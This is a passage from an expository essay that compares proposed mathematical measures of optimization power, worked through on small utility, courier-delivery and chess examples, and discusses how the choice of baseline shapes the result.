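The obvious remedy is to use utilities. This has its own difficulty, because a utility function has no natural unit or zero, much like temperature before anyone knew of absolute zero. If we double all the utilities, or add 100 to each, they still describe the same preferences. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel hoped to find a measure that respects this and does for optimization what Shannon's bits did for information. They wrote down six formal conditions for the score of an action, given a baseline and a utility function:

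1. *Continuity.* Small changes in the baseline, in the action's probabilities or in the utilities make only small changes in the score.
2. *Scaling.* Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number leaves the score alone.
3. *Translation.* So does adding the same number to all of them.
4. *Zero for no change.* An action with the same expected utility as the baseline scores zero.
5. *Strict monotonicity.* An action with a higher expected utility has a higher score.
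6. *Linearity.* If you toss a coin to choose between two actions, the score is the average of their scores, and likewise for other odds.

The sixth condition, linearity, is meant to preserve the analogy with information. It makes the score of an action an average of the scores of single outcomes, just as entropy is an average of the surprisals of single events. An informal seventh condition was that the measure should be interesting and not weird, and in particular that it should not just be expected utility again.

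The first six turn out to allow nothing except expected utility, shifted and rescaled. The proof is short. By linearity, the score of any action is an average of numbers attached to the outcomes, so call the number for outcome *x* *v*(*x*). By strict monotonicity, the average of *v* ranks every possible gamble in the same order as the average of the utility function *u*. A theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern implies that two functions which agree on the order of all gambles can differ only in their unit and zero point, so *v* is *u* multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. The fourth condition fixes the constant, since the baseline itself must score zero. What remains is

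$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{expected utility of the action} - \text{expected utility of the baseline}}{s}$$

where *s* is a positive unit that may depend on the baseline and the utilities. Scaling requires *s* to double when the utilities double, translation requires it to ignore any constant we add to them, and continuity requires it to vary smoothly.

One possible unit is the difference in utility between two chosen outcomes. If we choose the best and worst outcomes in the example, *s* is 4, so the sure middle outcome scores (3 − 2.33)/4, or 0.17, and the gamble scores −0.08. The order is now right, but these numbers aren't bits and don't measure improbability.

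People call this an impossibility result, though strictly it rules out only measures that meet the six conditions *and* the informal seventh. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel allow that some subtler choice of *s* might be interesting, but take the result as moderately strong evidence against it. A commenter on Altair's 2012 post had already suggested dividing by the standard deviation of the expected utilities of the agent's options. This would measure how far an action stands out from the alternatives, which seems useful, though it is a standard statistical idea and not a new theory of optimization.

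The fourth and fifth conditions also have a less obvious problem. A reader gave the example of someone who wants money and can either take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it. If the job pays more, it must score higher, even though the robbery is harder to pull off. Giving credit only for useful optimization would justify this, but the score would then measure how desirable the result is, while the original measure was about how hard the result would be to get by chance.

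### Giving up one of the conditions

Several proposals avoid the result by violating at least one of its conditions. It helps to try each one on the example with utilities 0, 3 and 4.

The first keeps Yudkowsky's logarithm but weights the outcomes by utility. It uses the share of the baseline's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least this good, rather than their share of the baseline probability, and counts utility upwards from the worst outcome. The best outcome supplies 4/7 of the total and so scores 0.81 bits. The middle and best outcomes together supply all of it, so the sure middle outcome scores 0 bits. The gamble averages 0.40 bits, so it still wrongly ranks above the sure middle outcome.

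One very bad outcome can also distort this measure, even if it never happens. Suppose we add a fourth outcome with a utility of −1,000 and no chance of occurring. Measured from there, the three real outcomes are worth 1,000, 1,003 and 1,004, which are almost the same. The best outcome now makes up about a third of the total and scores 1.58 bits, nearly twice its earlier score. As the added outcome gets worse, the score approaches the plain ranking score, so the measure loses the information about utilities that it was supposed to add. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, who had considered this measure, wrote that such an outcome would drive the score towards zero, but their formula gives the ranking score instead.

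Altair's 2012 proposal drops the third condition. Altair wanted the score to have the same sign as the change in expected utility, and wanted constant optimization power to produce exponential growth, because optimizers often use their gains to make further gains. The score is therefore the rate of change of expected utility divided by the absolute value of expected utility. Going from 100 to 110 then counts for as much as going from 10 to 11. In the example, the sure middle outcome raises expected utility by 0.67 from a base of 2.33 and scores 0.29. Adding 100 to every utility lowers the score to 0.007 without changing anyone's preferences. The score also becomes infinite when expected utility passes through zero.

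Altair was aware of both problems and suggested that utility might have a natural zero after all, at the point where an optimizer has no resources and so can't do anything. The idea is appealing for a company or an organism, but it's unclear what it would mean for a chess player who has lost. Another commenter on the post thought that the change in expected utility was enough by itself, since exponential growth should come from *increasing* optimization power.

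Scott Garrabrant, another researcher on the theory of agency, proposed giving up linearity. In this proposal, disturbance is how far an action moves the world from the baseline, whether for better or worse. Garrabrant measures it with the KL divergence of the baseline from the new distribution. The action's optimization is then the *least* disturbance that would have achieved at least as high an expected utility as the action did.

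To score the action that makes the middle outcome certain, we find the smallest change to the baseline that raises expected utility to 3. This change gives the three outcomes probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and its divergence from the baseline is 0.14 bits. The action scores only 0.14 bits because this slight shift would have raised expected utility just as much. For actions that lower expected utility, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel added a negative score, whose size is the smallest change needed to get back to the baseline's expected utility. The gamble scores −0.02 bits.

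This seems the most promising of the proposals, since it uses utilities, comes out in bits and puts the two actions in the right order. But without linearity, an action's score is no longer an average over outcomes, so there's no way to say how many bits a particular result was worth. The choice of divergence also has an odd consequence. Reaching an expected utility of 4 requires making the best outcome certain, and this divergence is infinite whenever a distribution rules out outcomes the baseline allows. So guaranteeing a one-in-three outcome scores infinitely many bits. Swapping the two distributions in the formula gives 1.58 bits instead, the same as Yudkowsky's score.

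The last proposal gives up scaling. Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, starts from the idea that optimizing a system means making it easy to describe in a particular code. If the goal is to build a house, the code has short descriptions for states of the world that contain a house and long ones for states that contain only piles of lumber, so building the house shortens the description. Wentworth shows that any utility function on a finite set of outcomes corresponds to a code of this kind, which is the code that would be most efficient if each outcome's probability were proportional to 2 raised to its utility. Maximizing expected utility is then the same as minimizing the average length of the description.

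Utilities of 0, 3 and 4 give weights of 1, 8 and 16, and description lengths of 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits. The sure middle outcome takes 1.64 bits, and the gamble averages 2.64. This 1-bit difference equals the difference in expected utility. Wentworth also splits the average length into the entropy of the outcome and its KL divergence from the probabilities behind the code. Both actions have a divergence of 1.64 bits, so the gamble is worse only because its result is less predictable. In this one precise sense, an optimizer may benefit from a predictable outcome, but the outcome must also be good, since a certain disaster has no entropy either.

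The equivalence is of little use as a measure of optimization power, however, because the number of bits is the gain in expected utility, measured in an arbitrary unit. The sure middle outcome saves 0.67 bits compared with the baseline, but 1.33 bits if we double the utilities. Wentworth notes that we can choose the unit freely, and offers the equivalence mainly as a way to interpret utility functions, where this does no harm.

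| Measure | Sure middle outcome | Even gamble | Conditions it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking only (Yudkowsky) | 0.58 bits | 0.79 bits | Continuity, zero for no change, monotonicity |
| Rescaled expected utility | 0.17 | −0.08 | None |
| Utility-weighted share | 0 bits | 0.40 bits | Continuity, zero for no change, monotonicity |
| Altair's rate | 0.29 | −0.14 | Translation |
| Garrabrant's least disturbance | 0.14 bits | −0.02 bits | Linearity |
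| Wentworth's bits saved | 0.67 bits | −0.33 bits | Scaling |

### An optimizer defined by axioms

Under the six conditions, a measure takes the situation before and after an action and returns a number. Cross and colleagues (2026) start with the number instead. Their "optimizer" is a rule that takes an amount of optimizing power *k*, a value function and a baseline, and returns the probabilities of the outcomes after optimization. The rule must have four properties. With zero power, the baseline is unchanged. More power never lowers the expected value. As power grows without limit, nearly all the probability ends up on outcomes close to the best, and the expected value approaches the highest possible.

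The last two properties are equivalent when values have an upper and a lower limit. Without an upper limit, one can hold without the other. Much like the gamble between the worst and best outcomes, a rule could put almost all of its probability on worthless states and a tiny amount on ever more valuable ones, so that the expected value rises while the result is almost always worthless. The third property excludes such a rule.

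The paper's main example is the *Boltzmann optimizer*, which multiplies each outcome's baseline probability by *e* raised to *k* times the outcome's utility, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. In the example with three outcomes, *k* = 0 gives the baseline, with an expected utility of 2.33. Expected utility rises to 3 at *k* = 0.27 and 3.68 at *k* = 1. At *k* = 10, the best outcome is practically certain.

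These axioms are much weaker than the six conditions. The first resembles the condition of zero for no change, and the second is monotonicity without strictness. No axiom corresponds to continuity or linearity. The paper allows a rule that jumps to a best outcome for every *k* above zero, so that a power of 0.001 does as much as a power of 1,000. Two different optimizers with the same *k* may therefore have nothing in common, and *k* is more a setting than a measurement. The axioms are still enough for the paper's purpose, which is to prove what happens to human values as power goes to infinity, whichever optimizer is used.

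We could still measure an agent by the *k* at which a Boltzmann optimizer would achieve the same expected utility. But *k* has the same problem as Wentworth's bits. If we double the utilities, half the *k* gives the same result. In one part of the paper, Cross and colleagues set the worst state to 0 and the best to 1, which removes the ambiguity but makes *k* depend on those two extremes. It is better to measure how far the probabilities have moved from the baseline instead. Among all distributions with a given expected utility, the Boltzmann optimizer's has the smallest KL divergence from the baseline. So if we swap the two distributions in Garrabrant's measure, as above, a Boltzmann optimizer causes the smallest disturbance that could produce that expected utility. For an expected utility of 3, this disturbance is 0.12 bits, and rescaling the utilities does not change it.

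### Whether a ranking is enough

Altair later rejected the demand for utilities. According to the 2023 draft, a system is optimizing if its state moves up some ordering over time, which doesn't require knowing *how much* better one state is than another. Utilities help an agent choose between gambles. A probe that rolls to the bottom of a crater makes no such choices and has no preferences, so Altair avoids even the term "preference ordering". On this view, looking for a utility-based measure means confusing optimization with agency, which is a special case of optimization.

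The ranking score also has the advantage, which the utility-based measures mostly lack, that optimization adds up over a sequence of steps. Altair defines the optimization between two states as the difference between their scores. In the three coin flips, going from one head to two is worth 0.81 bits and going from two to three is worth another 2 bits, for a total of 2.81 bits. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel had no condition about such sequences, and named such a condition as the most promising thing to work on next.

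The defence works as long as we are scoring results that have already happened. In Altair's framework the laws of the system are deterministic, so each starting state leads to one outcome, and the even gamble never comes up. The difficulty returns when chance is involved, as *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) argues. Suppose one agent gets the best outcome half the time and the third best otherwise, while another nearly always gets the second best and occasionally the fourth. We cannot tell from a ranking of the outcomes which agent did better. We could convert each outcome into bits and compare the averages, but then we are treating the bits as rewards to maximize, which the ranking was meant to avoid. *Order-theoretic optimization*, a wiki page that otherwise argues for defining optimization through orderings, also concedes that we typically need a probability measure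 or a utility function to say which of two processes optimizes more strongly.

This explains what went wrong in the original counterexample. Averaging the scores of 0, 0.58 and 1.58 bits treats them as utilities. The scores come from the baseline, not the agent, and they make the best outcome worth more than twice as much as the middle one. For an agent with utilities of 0, 3 and 4, the best outcome is worth only a third more. The same problem arises in chess, where a win counts for one point and a draw for half. If wins, draws and losses were equally likely in the baseline, a player who always draws would average 0.58 bits a game, and one who wins half the games and loses the rest would average 0.79, though both would score the same number of points.

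One possible repair comes from Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), which suggests scoring the plan if we know the agent's utility function and the probable consequences of its plans. The score measures how unlikely a random plan is to have at least as high an expected utility, so the utilities determine how the plans rank. Suppose an agent can make any of the three outcomes certain or take an even gamble between any two. These six plans have expected utilities of 4, 3.5, 3, 2, 1.5 and 0. If all six are equally likely in the baseline, the sure middle outcome ranks third and scores 1 bit, and the gamble between worst and best ranks fourth and scores 0.58 bits. The scores put the two plans in the right order, and rescaling the utilities doesn't change them. But if we add a hundred foolish plans to the baseline, the same two plans score 5.1 and 4.7 bits.

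## How the number depends on the baseline

Adding a hundred foolish plans to the baseline raised the score of the guaranteed middle outcome from 1 bit to 5.1 bits, although the plan, its result and the agent's utilities stayed the same. Anyone who reports a score therefore has to decide what would have happened otherwise, and people have given very different answers.

### One delivery, five baselines

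Suppose a courier leaves a depot with a parcel and drives ten blocks, going either north or east on each block. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible routes, and they end at 11 different corners. The courier delivers the parcel to a customer at the corner ten blocks due east, and we only care whether it arrives.

If we count the 11 corners equally, the courier has hit one target in 11, which is 3.46 bits. If the baseline is the courier doing nothing, and the customer would have had a 5% chance of fetching the parcel, the delivery scores 4.32 bits. A courier who tossed a coin on every block would drive east ten times in a row once in 1,024 attempts, so the delivery scores 10 bits against that baseline. Compared with a typical person, it scores only 0.07 bits if 95% of people could have made the delivery.

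The remaining baseline is a random computer program, with shorter programs more likely. In a very simple language, for example, each program is a pattern of moves that the courier repeats until the tenth block. The number of coin tosses needed to get heads sets the pattern's length, and one further toss sets each move. "Always east" is a pattern of length one, so its probability is ½ × ½, or 1/4. Longer patterns made up only of "east" give the same route and bring the total to about 1/3, which makes the delivery worth 1.58 bits.

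Now move the customer to the corner five blocks east and five blocks north, which 252 of the 1,024 routes reach.

| Baseline | Customer ten blocks east | Customer five east, five north |
|---|---|---|
| Every end state counted equally | 3.46 bits | 3.46 bits |
| The courier does nothing | 4.32 bits | 4.32 bits |
| Random moves | 10 bits | 2.02 bits |
| Random programs, shorter ones more likely | 1.58 bits | 2.77 bits |
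| A typical person | 0.07 bits | 0.07 bits |

The first delivery is much harder than the second when compared with random moves, because only one route leads to its destination, but it is easier when compared with random programs, because driving straight on is a simple rule. Since the choice of baseline changes which delivery counts as the greater achievement, no conversion factor could reconcile the two measurements.

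Most of these baselines also require a list of possible end states, and a longer list gives a higher score. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, published several objections to the measure in 2012. One of his examples is an agent that has to print a number and wants it to be as low as possible. The agent prints zero, which scores 33 bits if the printer can handle ten digits and 66 bits if it can handle twenty, though the task is no harder.

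Doing nothing is the natural baseline for someone deciding whether to act. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggests either this or some default action. With the first baseline, if the customer could never have fetched the parcel, the delivery scores infinitely many bits, and so does every other delivery that could not have happened if the agent did nothing.

When the baseline is random actions, the score depends on what we count as a single action. The courier's choices were "north" and "east". If we randomized the steering wheel and the pedals instead, the van would rarely leave the depot, so even an ordinary delivery would get a very high score.

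People seem to use a typical person as the baseline when they call something impressive. According to *Measuring Optimization Power*, a solution we find without noticing any effort seems probable to us, so we give it little credit, even if a chimpanzee could never find it. Yudkowsky thought this was one reason people in 2008 said there had been no progress in AI. The programs of the time did far better than random noise but often failed to find solutions that people considered obvious.

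### Scoring the program instead of the route

The random programs come from the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, who scores an agent's *policy*, which is its rule for choosing an action after any series of observations. Once we fix the agent's goal and beliefs, the idea is essentially Yudkowsky's, with policies in place of outcomes. We ask how likely a random program is to do at least as well as the agent. The shortest such program usually accounts for much of the probability, so Kosoy uses its length and then subtracts two costs:

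$$g = \text{length of the shortest program that does as well} - \text{bits for the goal} - \text{bits for the beliefs}$$

In the courier's language, "always east" is 2 bits long, compared with 1.58 bits for all the successful programs together. Subtracting the bits needed to state the goal rules out goals made up after the fact, as it did in Yudkowsky's measure.

Kosoy's later version, in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), doesn't require us to know the agent's goal. It searches over all computable utility functions for the interpretation that gives the agent the highest score. Kosoy reads this score as the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency. A policy can never score much more than the length of its own shortest description, because the policy itself is one of those that perform at least as well as it does.

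Like the length of a program, this score changes by at most a fixed amount when we change the programming language. Kosoy contrasts it with Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's intelligence measure, which has no comparable guarantee. Their measure averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. For scores as small as the delivery's, the choice of language still matters. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) describes this choice as a long-standing open question with no answer in sight.

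A more serious difficulty is that some very capable programs are short. A program that plays perfect chess by trying every possible continuation takes few lines to write, though no computer could finish running it. If time and memory aren't counted, even perfect chess gets a low score. Kosoy treats the version that leaves them out as a toy model and has proposed another that includes them. That version uses the logarithm of the time, so searching through 2ⁿ possibilities counts about as much as writing *n* bits of the answer into the program.

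### An average performance scores 1.44 bits

Suppose we rank deliveries by speed, timed so finely that there are no ties, and take typical couriers as the baseline. We might expect a typical courier to average zero. In fact the average is 1.44 bits. Let *T* be the baseline probability of a result at least as good as the one achieved. If the results come from the baseline itself, *T* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and so

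$$
\begin{aligned}
P(T \le t) &= t \\
\text{average score} &= \int_0^1 -\log_2 t \; dt \\
&= \left[\frac{t - t\ln t}{\ln 2}\right]_0^1 = \frac{1}{\ln 2} \approx 1.44 \text{ bits}
\end{aligned}
$$

The average score is above zero because no score can be negative, so bad results never cancel out good ones. This helps explain why the measure fails the condition that an action no better than the baseline should score zero. The average is lower when only a few results are possible. It was 1.1 bits for eight equally likely outcomes, and it is half a bit for a fair coin.

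The simplest correction is to subtract 1.44 from every score when the outcomes are continuous. A delivery then scores above zero only if it is among the fastest 37%. A comment under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* proposes a similar correction by analogy with information theory. It treats a distribution's average score against itself as a kind of entropy, and subtracts this from the score against the baseline to get a counterpart of the KL divergence. The difference is zero when an agent matches the baseline, as it should be. But this "entropy" is 1.44 bits for every continuous distribution, however wide or narrow, so it doesn't measure uncertainty.

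The same calculation helps with a question that Armstrong asked in *How to measure optimisation power*, which is what exactly we mean when we explain a one-in-a-million result, as people usually do, by saying it would take a million random tries to find something as good. A million tries is the average wait for such a result, but a given million tries has only a 63% chance of producing one. We could instead imagine an agent that makes *N* random tries and keeps the best. It averages 1.44 bits with one try, 10.8 with a thousand, and 20.8 with a million, a little more than the usual 19.9 bits for a one-in-a-million result. Once *N* is large, each further bit requires about twice as many tries.

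### Forgetting the agent

The baseline is supposed to describe the world without the agent's optimization, but the observer's real beliefs include the agent. In 2023 Demski applied this to the airport drive. If we sampled journeys from the visitor's beliefs, the friend's turns would vary, but the car would still arrive nearly every time. With the visitor's 99% confidence as the baseline, arriving counts as 0.01 bits of optimization. To get the 10 bits we calculated earlier, the visitor has to forget that the friend is steering towards the airport while remembering everything else about cars and streets. Demski accepts that this is often easy, but suspects that a general procedure would need an "agency detector", because you can't forget an agent until you have identified it. If so, we could use the measure to test something we already suspect is an agent, but not to find agents in the first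 place.

Armstrong encountered a related problem in 2012. Suppose we say that eight final states of the world were equally likely without the agent, and the agent then brought about the seventh. The world it brought about contains the agent and the original eight don't, so it can't exactly match any of them. To compare them, we have to ignore some of the detail, including the agent itself. This is easy if we only care whether a parcel was delivered, since "delivered" means the same thing whether or not the courier exists. It is much harder for an agent such as a government, which affects almost everything we might compare.

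Altair replied to Demski that people forget agents all the time. When we admire a friend's competence, we imagine what a typical person would have done in the same situation and notice the difference. Sometimes we have no agent in mind to forget. Someone who climbs a hill expecting a forest and finds a grid of suburban houses had not thought of an optimizer until then, so their surprise is already a comparison with a world without one. Altair also suggested a baseline that doesn't require us to find the agent. We could measure how far each of the system's possible trajectories moves up the ranking and compare the observed trajectory with the average. The average would include the agent's own trajectories, but the others would far outweigh them.

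Demski remained sceptical that there is a satisfying mathematical version of what people do when they forget an agent, though the reply does show that the operation makes sense in ordinary cases. Using the set of all trajectories does less to avoid choosing a baseline, because we need probabilities to take an average, and Altair agrees that this is itself a baseline. Altair thinks optimization only has meaning relative to some other expectation. With a *shuffled baseline*, we forget only part of the agent, keeping the forecast frequencies of its actions but breaking their link to facts the predictor doesn't know.

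Another reader objected that if the score depends on what we expect, then someone who knows everything will find no optimizers anywhere. Altair answered that the score measures how surprised we *would* be if we believed that no optimizer was present, and learning how the optimizer works doesn't change that. This answer holds as long as the baseline stays fixed. If the observer keeps adding what they learn about the agent to the baseline, the score will shrink towards zero, just as Alice's Vingean agency did when Bob came to understand her.

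### Tacos, kings and buttons

A commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that choosing the default distribution is "the entire problem". Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, but both get the same score if we count all possible states equally. We can fix this with a baseline in which tacos are rarer in the desert. If someone who wandered about for an hour would end up with a taco one time in eight in Berkeley and one time in a million in the desert, the scores are 3 bits and about 20. But these scores come entirely from the two probabilities, which amount to a judgement of how hard the task is, and that is what we wanted to measure.

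The commenter also imagined two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but pressing the first scores vastly more bits. Armstrong similarly observed that an idiot king has more optimization power than a brilliant peasant, and he accepted this because the measure is meant to describe how powerful a system actually is. If the baseline put someone else on the throne, most of the king's bits would disappear. Whether we should count them depends on whether we want to know what the king will bring about or how well he thinks.

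The objection therefore seems right, but the measure is still useful when two agents face the same task, because we can score both against the same baseline. When the scores are probabilities of success turned into bits, as in the delivery example, even a poor baseline will put two results from that task in the right order. We can't trust comparisons between tasks, such as "a taco in the desert against a taco in Berkeley".

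### A score is not a strength of evidence

The reader who pointed out under *Measuring Optimization Power* that a 10-bit result can count against an optimizer also compared the score to a p-value. Researchers use p-values to test hypotheses and often mistake them for the strength of their evidence. Both the score and the p-value are based on a *tail probability*, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The reader thought the score might work if an optimizer were equally likely to achieve any number of bits.

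If outcomes are continuous and an optimizer's score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 bits, it has a 1 in 100 chance of scoring between 10 and 11 bits. The baseline's chance is 1/1,024 − 1/2,048, or 1 in 2,048. Such a score therefore favours the optimizer by about 20 to 1, well short of the 1,000 to 1 that a reader might infer from "10 bits". A score between 3 and 4 bits favours chance by about 6 to 1, while a score between 50 and 51 bits favours the optimizer by more than 20 trillion to 1. Yudkowsky's claim that high scores are strong evidence therefore holds under this assumption, but only when the score is high enough to offset the spread of the optimizer's probability across many possible scores.

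### Whether Deep Blue gains power by playing more games

Bits add up over independent tasks, so an agent can raise its total by repeating a task without becoming any stronger. One of Yudkowsky's readers imagined a machine that solves a small puzzle with eight equally likely states. It scores 3 bits the first time and has 6 bits after solving the puzzle again. The thermostat's 730 bits add up the same way, at 2 bits a day for a year. The reader proposed separating the optimization a machine has exerted, which grows with every puzzle, from its power, which is the average we expect it to exert each time. Using the expected score also makes the measure less sensitive to luck.

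Yudkowsky had noticed two ways to count optimization. For its programmers, Deep Blue was a single piece of work, while Deep Blue itself had to optimize every game separately. Choosing between them means choosing a baseline. Suppose the courier makes the delivery to the eastern corner on a hundred days. Random moves would succeed on all hundred days with a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so the score against random moves is 1,000 bits. Against random programs it is still 1.58 bits, because a program that gets the first delivery right will almost certainly get the others right too. On this second baseline, winning another game adds nothing to Deep Blue's score unless some simpler programs that could have won the earlier games would lose the new one.

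Adding up scores also adds up the 1.44 bits that a typical performer earns on average. A typical courier, ranked by speed against other typical couriers, will collect about 144 bits over a hundred deliveries. Nearly half of all typical couriers would collect at least as many, so the total is worth only about 1 bit when it is scored as a single result against other couriers' totals.

### Effort and computing cost

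The formula doesn't include time, memory or the number of attempts. Legg objected that under it, a simple algorithm that tries every possibility would have immense optimization power. Tim Tyler, a frequent commenter on these posts, saw little point in a measure of "power" that gave a brain-dead algorithm the top score, and suggested that "factor" would be a better word.

Armstrong criticized the measure in other respects, but *How to measure optimisation power* argues that the score already includes these costs because it depends on what the agent achieves. For example, if someone will smash an AI in a year unless it produces something, and it spends the year on an exhaustive search that it never finishes, it will score zero. Tyler largely accepted this but pointed out that the same search would then get different scores after ten minutes and after ten years. Armstrong agreed that the score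 applies to a whole system, including its hardware and power supply, and not to an algorithm alone.

Tasks whose solutions are equally improbable can still differ enormously in difficulty. In the same discussion, a reader compared subtraction, where you get two numbers and have to find a third that makes a sum come out right, with a standard problem in logic. In the logic problem, you get a formula and have to find which of its variables to make true so that the whole formula is true. If the missing number has 100 binary digits, and the formula has 100 variables and just one solution, a random guess succeeds one time in 2¹⁰⁰ in both cases, so both answers are worth 100 bits. But any calculator can subtract, while nobody knows a method for the logic problem that is fast in every case.

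Yudkowsky answered objections of this kind by saying that difficulty depends on who is searching. A problem that one mind solves with a short program can be too hard for another, and a sufficiently advanced mind might find chess trivial. He deliberately left difficulty out of the measure, and he counts resources only when defining intelligence as *efficient* optimization. A later commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* called the two quantities power and effort. Power is what you notice about other minds when you look at their effects on the world and ignore how they work. Effort depends on the method of search and is what computer scientists study when they count steps. Vingean uncertainty seems to involve both, since the weak chess player can't predict Kasparov's moves because finding them takes more effort than the player can supply.

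### Flint's basins of attraction

Flint avoids removing the agent by treating it and its surroundings as one system. The *basin of attraction* is the broad range of starting states that lead to the target. *The ground of optimization* gives the example of builders sealed in a chamber with materials, food and a blueprint. If someone takes down a wall of the house during the night, the builders put it back and still finish the house. We can see this by starting the chamber in different ways, interfering with it and watching where it ends up, so we don't have to imagine it without builders.

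Daniel Filan, another AI researcher, gives two examples that are problems for Yudkowsky's measure. The first is a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle. If each molecule would otherwise be equally likely to be inside or outside, the measure credits the cap with one bit per molecule, or more than 10²⁵ bits for half a litre. Flint doesn't count the capped bottle as an optimizing system, because a molecule placed outside shows no tendency to go back in. The other example is the liver of someone who is trying to get rich. Without a liver the person would make no money, so a baseline without the liver credits the liver with the fortune. Flint replies that the person and the economy together form an optimizing system, and that asking which part does the optimizing may have no answer, like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

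We still have to measure the basin, and it is easy to get wrong. Flint's first example is a short program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving an estimate. The code as printed doesn't always reach the right answer if you overwrite the estimate while it is running, although the essay says it will do so from any number. If you change the estimate to −1, the program heads for *minus* the square root of two, and if you change it to 100, each new estimate is further from the answer than the last.

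Flint's account lacks several things that Yudkowsky's provides. It can't score a single result, such as one won game, because it depends on where the system would have gone from other starting points. It also doesn't produce a single number, since robustness involves both how many kinds of disturbance a system can survive and how large they can be. And when no part of the system clearly does the optimizing, it doesn't identify an agent, whereas a predictor's uncertainty is about a particular agent.

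Calling the target "small" also requires a baseline. The target has to be small relative to the basin, and we can only compare their sizes if we have some way of weighing configurations. Given such a weighting, Yudkowsky's score for reaching the target is minus the base-two logarithm of the target's share of the basin, with a random point in the basin as the baseline.

### Optimization pressure as distance from a uniform choice

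*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, March 2026) includes a baseline in its definition of optimization pressure. The paper studies an AI system that pursues a fixed objective which only approximates what its designer wants. It calls a policy *uninformed* if the policy contains no information about the environment or the designer's true preferences. A typical example is an untrained neural network with random settings. If such a network controlled a humanoid robot, the robot would probably fall over and stay there.

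The baseline, *P*₀, is a uniform distribution over the best uninformed policies, which are the ones that the designer would expect to do best before anyone learns anything. The agent then chooses a distribution *P* over policies that maximizes

$$\lambda \times \text{expected reward under the approximate objective} - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_0)$$

The number λ is the optimization pressure. The higher it is, the further the agent moves from the baseline for a given reward.

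In the courier example, if the customer is equally likely to live at any of the 11 corners, every route has the same 1 in 11 chance of success, so *P*₀ is uniform over all 1,024 routes. Suppose the courier then gets a reward of 1 for reaching the eastern corner. At λ = 6.93, the courier takes the right route half the time, and the KL divergence from the baseline is 4.0 bits. As λ grows, the divergence approaches 10 bits, the score we got with random moves as the baseline. Like the *k* of the Boltzmann optimizer, λ depends on the units of the reward, but the divergence doesn't.

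The definition works less well when some uninformed policies are better than others. If the customer is more likely to live at one corner than at any other, the best uninformed routes all lead there. *P*₀ then gives every other route a probability of zero, so taking one would mean an infinite divergence. The courier will therefore never deliver the parcel anywhere else, however high the pressure.

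Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that maximizes the approximate objective without such restraint fails catastrophically unless the designer supplies an enormous amount of information about what they want. They also prove that even with very little information, some objective and some level of pressure would do better than the best uninformed policy, but this theorem gives no method for finding the right level. They also assume that uninformed behaviour is harmless. This is plausible for their example of a coding agent at an electricity company, whose random output nobody would accept, but less so for a van with random steering.

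Developers often restrain a language model by penalizing its distance from the model they had before the final stage of training. That baseline has already learned a great deal from human writing, so an agent ten bits away from it would be very different from an agent ten bits away from an untrained network.

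## Turning the predictability gap into a number

A number for Vingean uncertainty has to start from the predictor's forecasts. The simplest candidate is the predictability gap,

$$\text{gap} = H(A) - H(O)$$

where *H*(*A*) is the predictor's entropy over the agent's actions and *H*(*O*) is their entropy over the outcome.

### What goes wrong with the simple gap

Suppose the friend driving to the airport comes to ten intersections, each with two ways to go. The visitor thinks both ways are equally likely and is certain the friend will reach the airport, so the gap is 10 bits. If the visitor must also predict when the friend will switch on the indicator before each turn, and considers 16 different seconds equally likely, each intersection adds 4 bits. The gap is then 50 bits, although the friend drives exactly as before. It would grow without limit if we timed the indicator more and more finely.

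The gap also grows with variety in the actions that makes no difference to the result. A friend who tosses a coin whenever two streets are equally good has a larger gap than one who always takes the same street. When the actions alone determine the outcome, as all the moves of a chess game do, the gap equals the uncertainty about the actions that remains after the predictor learns the outcome. It therefore measures how many ways there were to get the same result, so an agent can have a large gap without being good at anything.

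*A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) treats a similar quantity as something to keep low. It considers an agent's internal state, its action and the next state of the world. Backward uncertainty is how unsure we are about the internal state and the action once we know the next state of the world. Forward uncertainty is how unsure we are about that next state once we know the internal state and the action. According to the paper, intelligent action requires both to be low. That requirement discourages pointless variety, but neither quantity depends on whether the result was good.

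Capable agents may also show less variation that serves no goal. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) points out that an agent has to randomize its actions to get as much information as possible into the world through them, whereas an agent rationally pursuing a goal tends to make one fixed choice in each situation. The paper calls these opposite activities.

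Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, tries to reward unpredictability and control together. The score is a weighted sum, mainly of an agent's curiosity and its *empowerment*, which is the largest amount of information its actions could carry about what happens next. Because the two are added, a high value of one can make up for a low value of the other. Curiosity is defined as the error in the agent's own predictions, so the score doesn't measure how well anyone else can predict the agent. Kapelko also describes agents as minimizing the sum, which with positive weights would mean minimizing their own control. Kapelko admits that the definition rests on rather weak formal grounds.

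The simple gap is most misleading for an opponent who moves at random. If there are 30 legal moves on each turn, 40 random moves have an entropy of 196.3 bits. A predictor who is 99% sure that this opponent will lose has a gap of 196.2 bits, compared with 119.5 bits for our invented Kasparov game. Dividing by the number of moves doesn't help, because the random player still scores 4.9 bits per move, compared with Kasparov's 3.

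### Shuffling the actions

A randomized copy of Kasparov does far worse than Kasparov, while a randomized copy of the random opponent does no worse than the original. We can measure this difference with the shuffled baseline, which breaks the link between an agent's actions and whatever the predictor doesn't know, and shows how much worse the agent does as a result.

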